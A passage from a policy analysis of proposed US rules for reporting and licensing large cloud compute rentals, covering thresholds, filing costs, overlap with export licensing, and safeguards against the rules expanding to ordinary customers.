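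Voluntary checks work best when a customer's behaviour hurts the provider, as a hacker's does. The Singapore company pays its bills and doesn't attack anyone. An American provider could ask for the parent's name and write a ban on military work into the contract, but it would have little commercial reason to refuse the order. Companies do sometimes give up revenue voluntarily, as Anthropic did in September 2025 when it stopped selling its AI services to companies with majority owners in China and certain other countries.

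### What a separate regime would add

Neither KYC nor export licensing was designed to show the government who uses the most compute. An article in Issues in Science and Technology treats the cloud as critical infrastructure and calls the lack of oversight of security-relevant operations a "glaring gap". A compute-access regime would address that gap for customers few people want to license, such as a French laboratory or an American start-up renting 8,000 chips. Neither the 2024 KYC proposal nor the Remote Access Security Act would cover the start-up.

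For the Singapore company, officials could combine two threshold reports from the American providers with the two foreign licence applications. They would then see all 69 million chip-hours before the rental began, even if the company had lied about its other orders.

A regime that only collected reports could leave officials with little power to stop a rental they thought dangerous. BIS could refuse the Malaysian and Japanese licences, but it would need an emergency order or a new licensing power to stop the American half.

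The reports should be cheap. If providers filed 2,000 a year and each took 40 hours at $150 an hour, they would cost $12 million a year. These figures are assumptions, but the cost could be several times higher and still fall well below BIS's upper estimate for the 2024 rule. Audits would cost more, though probably much less than a charge of one cent per chip-hour would raise. If customers rented all of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents for a year, that charge would raise $1.75 billion. A charge of a tenth of a cent would raise up to $175 million, more than BIS's enforcement budget for 2026.

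If Congress only wants to keep compute from Chinese-owned companies, it would do better to extend licensing and attach reporting conditions. A separate category makes more sense if Congress also wants to know about the largest users from other countries, or wants to keep Chinese rentals of compute in the United States legal but visible to regulators.

### Would providers have to report the same facts twice?

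In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that its customer-identification proposal did not duplicate or conflict with any federal rule. Since then, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has added customer checks for some licensed chips, and the November rule has added due diligence on ownership. A Japanese data centre that applies for a licence to serve the Singapore company will already have to document the customer, its parent and the chips, so it could reasonably object to repeating those facts in a threshold report.

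An American provider with chips in Virginia has a weaker objection, since no current rule makes it report the rental at all.

A single filing would remove most of the overlap. The licence application would count as the threshold report, and the data centre would add the actual chip-hours later. The two thresholds are fairly close, since 758 H100s, the limit in the November rule, would run for 6.6 million chip-hours in a year, compared with the illustrative reporting floor of 5 million. They would still cover some different rentals because the export limit doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented, but providers could calculate both numbers from the same billing records.

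A single form also needs a single ownership test, and the ultimate-parent test in the November rule is the obvious choice because BIS has extended the suspension of its alternative, the Affiliates Rule, until 10 January 2027. Even with a shared American form, providers will have to file twice if Malaysia creates its own register, unless the two governments accept the same form.

SIIA and its allies also asked BIS to consider AI reporting separately from customer identification, and more thoroughly. Their request doesn't amount to support for a new regime, but separating the two would let the government collect reports on large rentals without first making providers check every foreign customer, including hobbyists.

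### Would the powers spread to ordinary customers?

There is good reason to worry that rules in this area will grow beyond their original purpose. Trump's 2021 order targeted foreign hackers, but the proposed rule to implement it, issued in 2024, also covered AI training. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the rule's definition of cloud infrastructure included proxy services and domain name resolution, which turns web addresses into numerical ones. The Consumer Choice Center (2024) thought the definition covered essentially any cloud service, and warned that providers would have to keep customers' card numbers, addresses and other personal details.

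BIS also refused to exempt small providers, arguing that even a small company could give attackers a way into the wider network. That concern about hacking is sensible, but it does not apply to a rule about renting millions of chip-hours.

Congress could write the 5-million-hour threshold into law as a floor that the supervisor could raise but not lower. This would assure individuals renting a few machines that the regime wouldn't cover them. But a fixed threshold can come to cover more people over time. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for cash reports in 1972, when that sum was worth roughly $80,000 in today's money, so inflation has extended it to much smaller transactions. Falling compute prices would have the same effect. If the price halved every two years, the 5 million hours that cost $10 million today would cost $2.5 million in four years. Congress could address this by also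 capping the number of customers covered, perhaps at the 1,000 largest.

As developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, officials may have good reason to lower the threshold, but because of the floor they would need a vote in Congress to do it.

**A five-year sunset** would suit a field that changes this fast. The Senate's Remote Access Security Act would expire after ten years. Congress would have to debate whether to renew the law, but it might not narrow it. When Congress renewed section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a major foreign-surveillance power, in April 2024, it widened the definition of the companies that must assist. Civil-liberties groups warned that the new wording could cover data centres and even landlords.

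Each year the supervisor could publish how many customers the providers reported, how many of those were American, how often officials searched the records, and how many rentals the government stopped. Congress and the press would then notice if the number of reported customers rose from, say, 1,000 to 10,000.

These limits protect small customers much better than large ones. A government in a dispute with an AI developer could still use the developer's reports to learn when the developer's next training run would start, and annual statistics would not reveal an individual improper search. For large customers, a ban on unrelated uses matters more, and someone outside the agency should be able to inspect the search log to enforce it.
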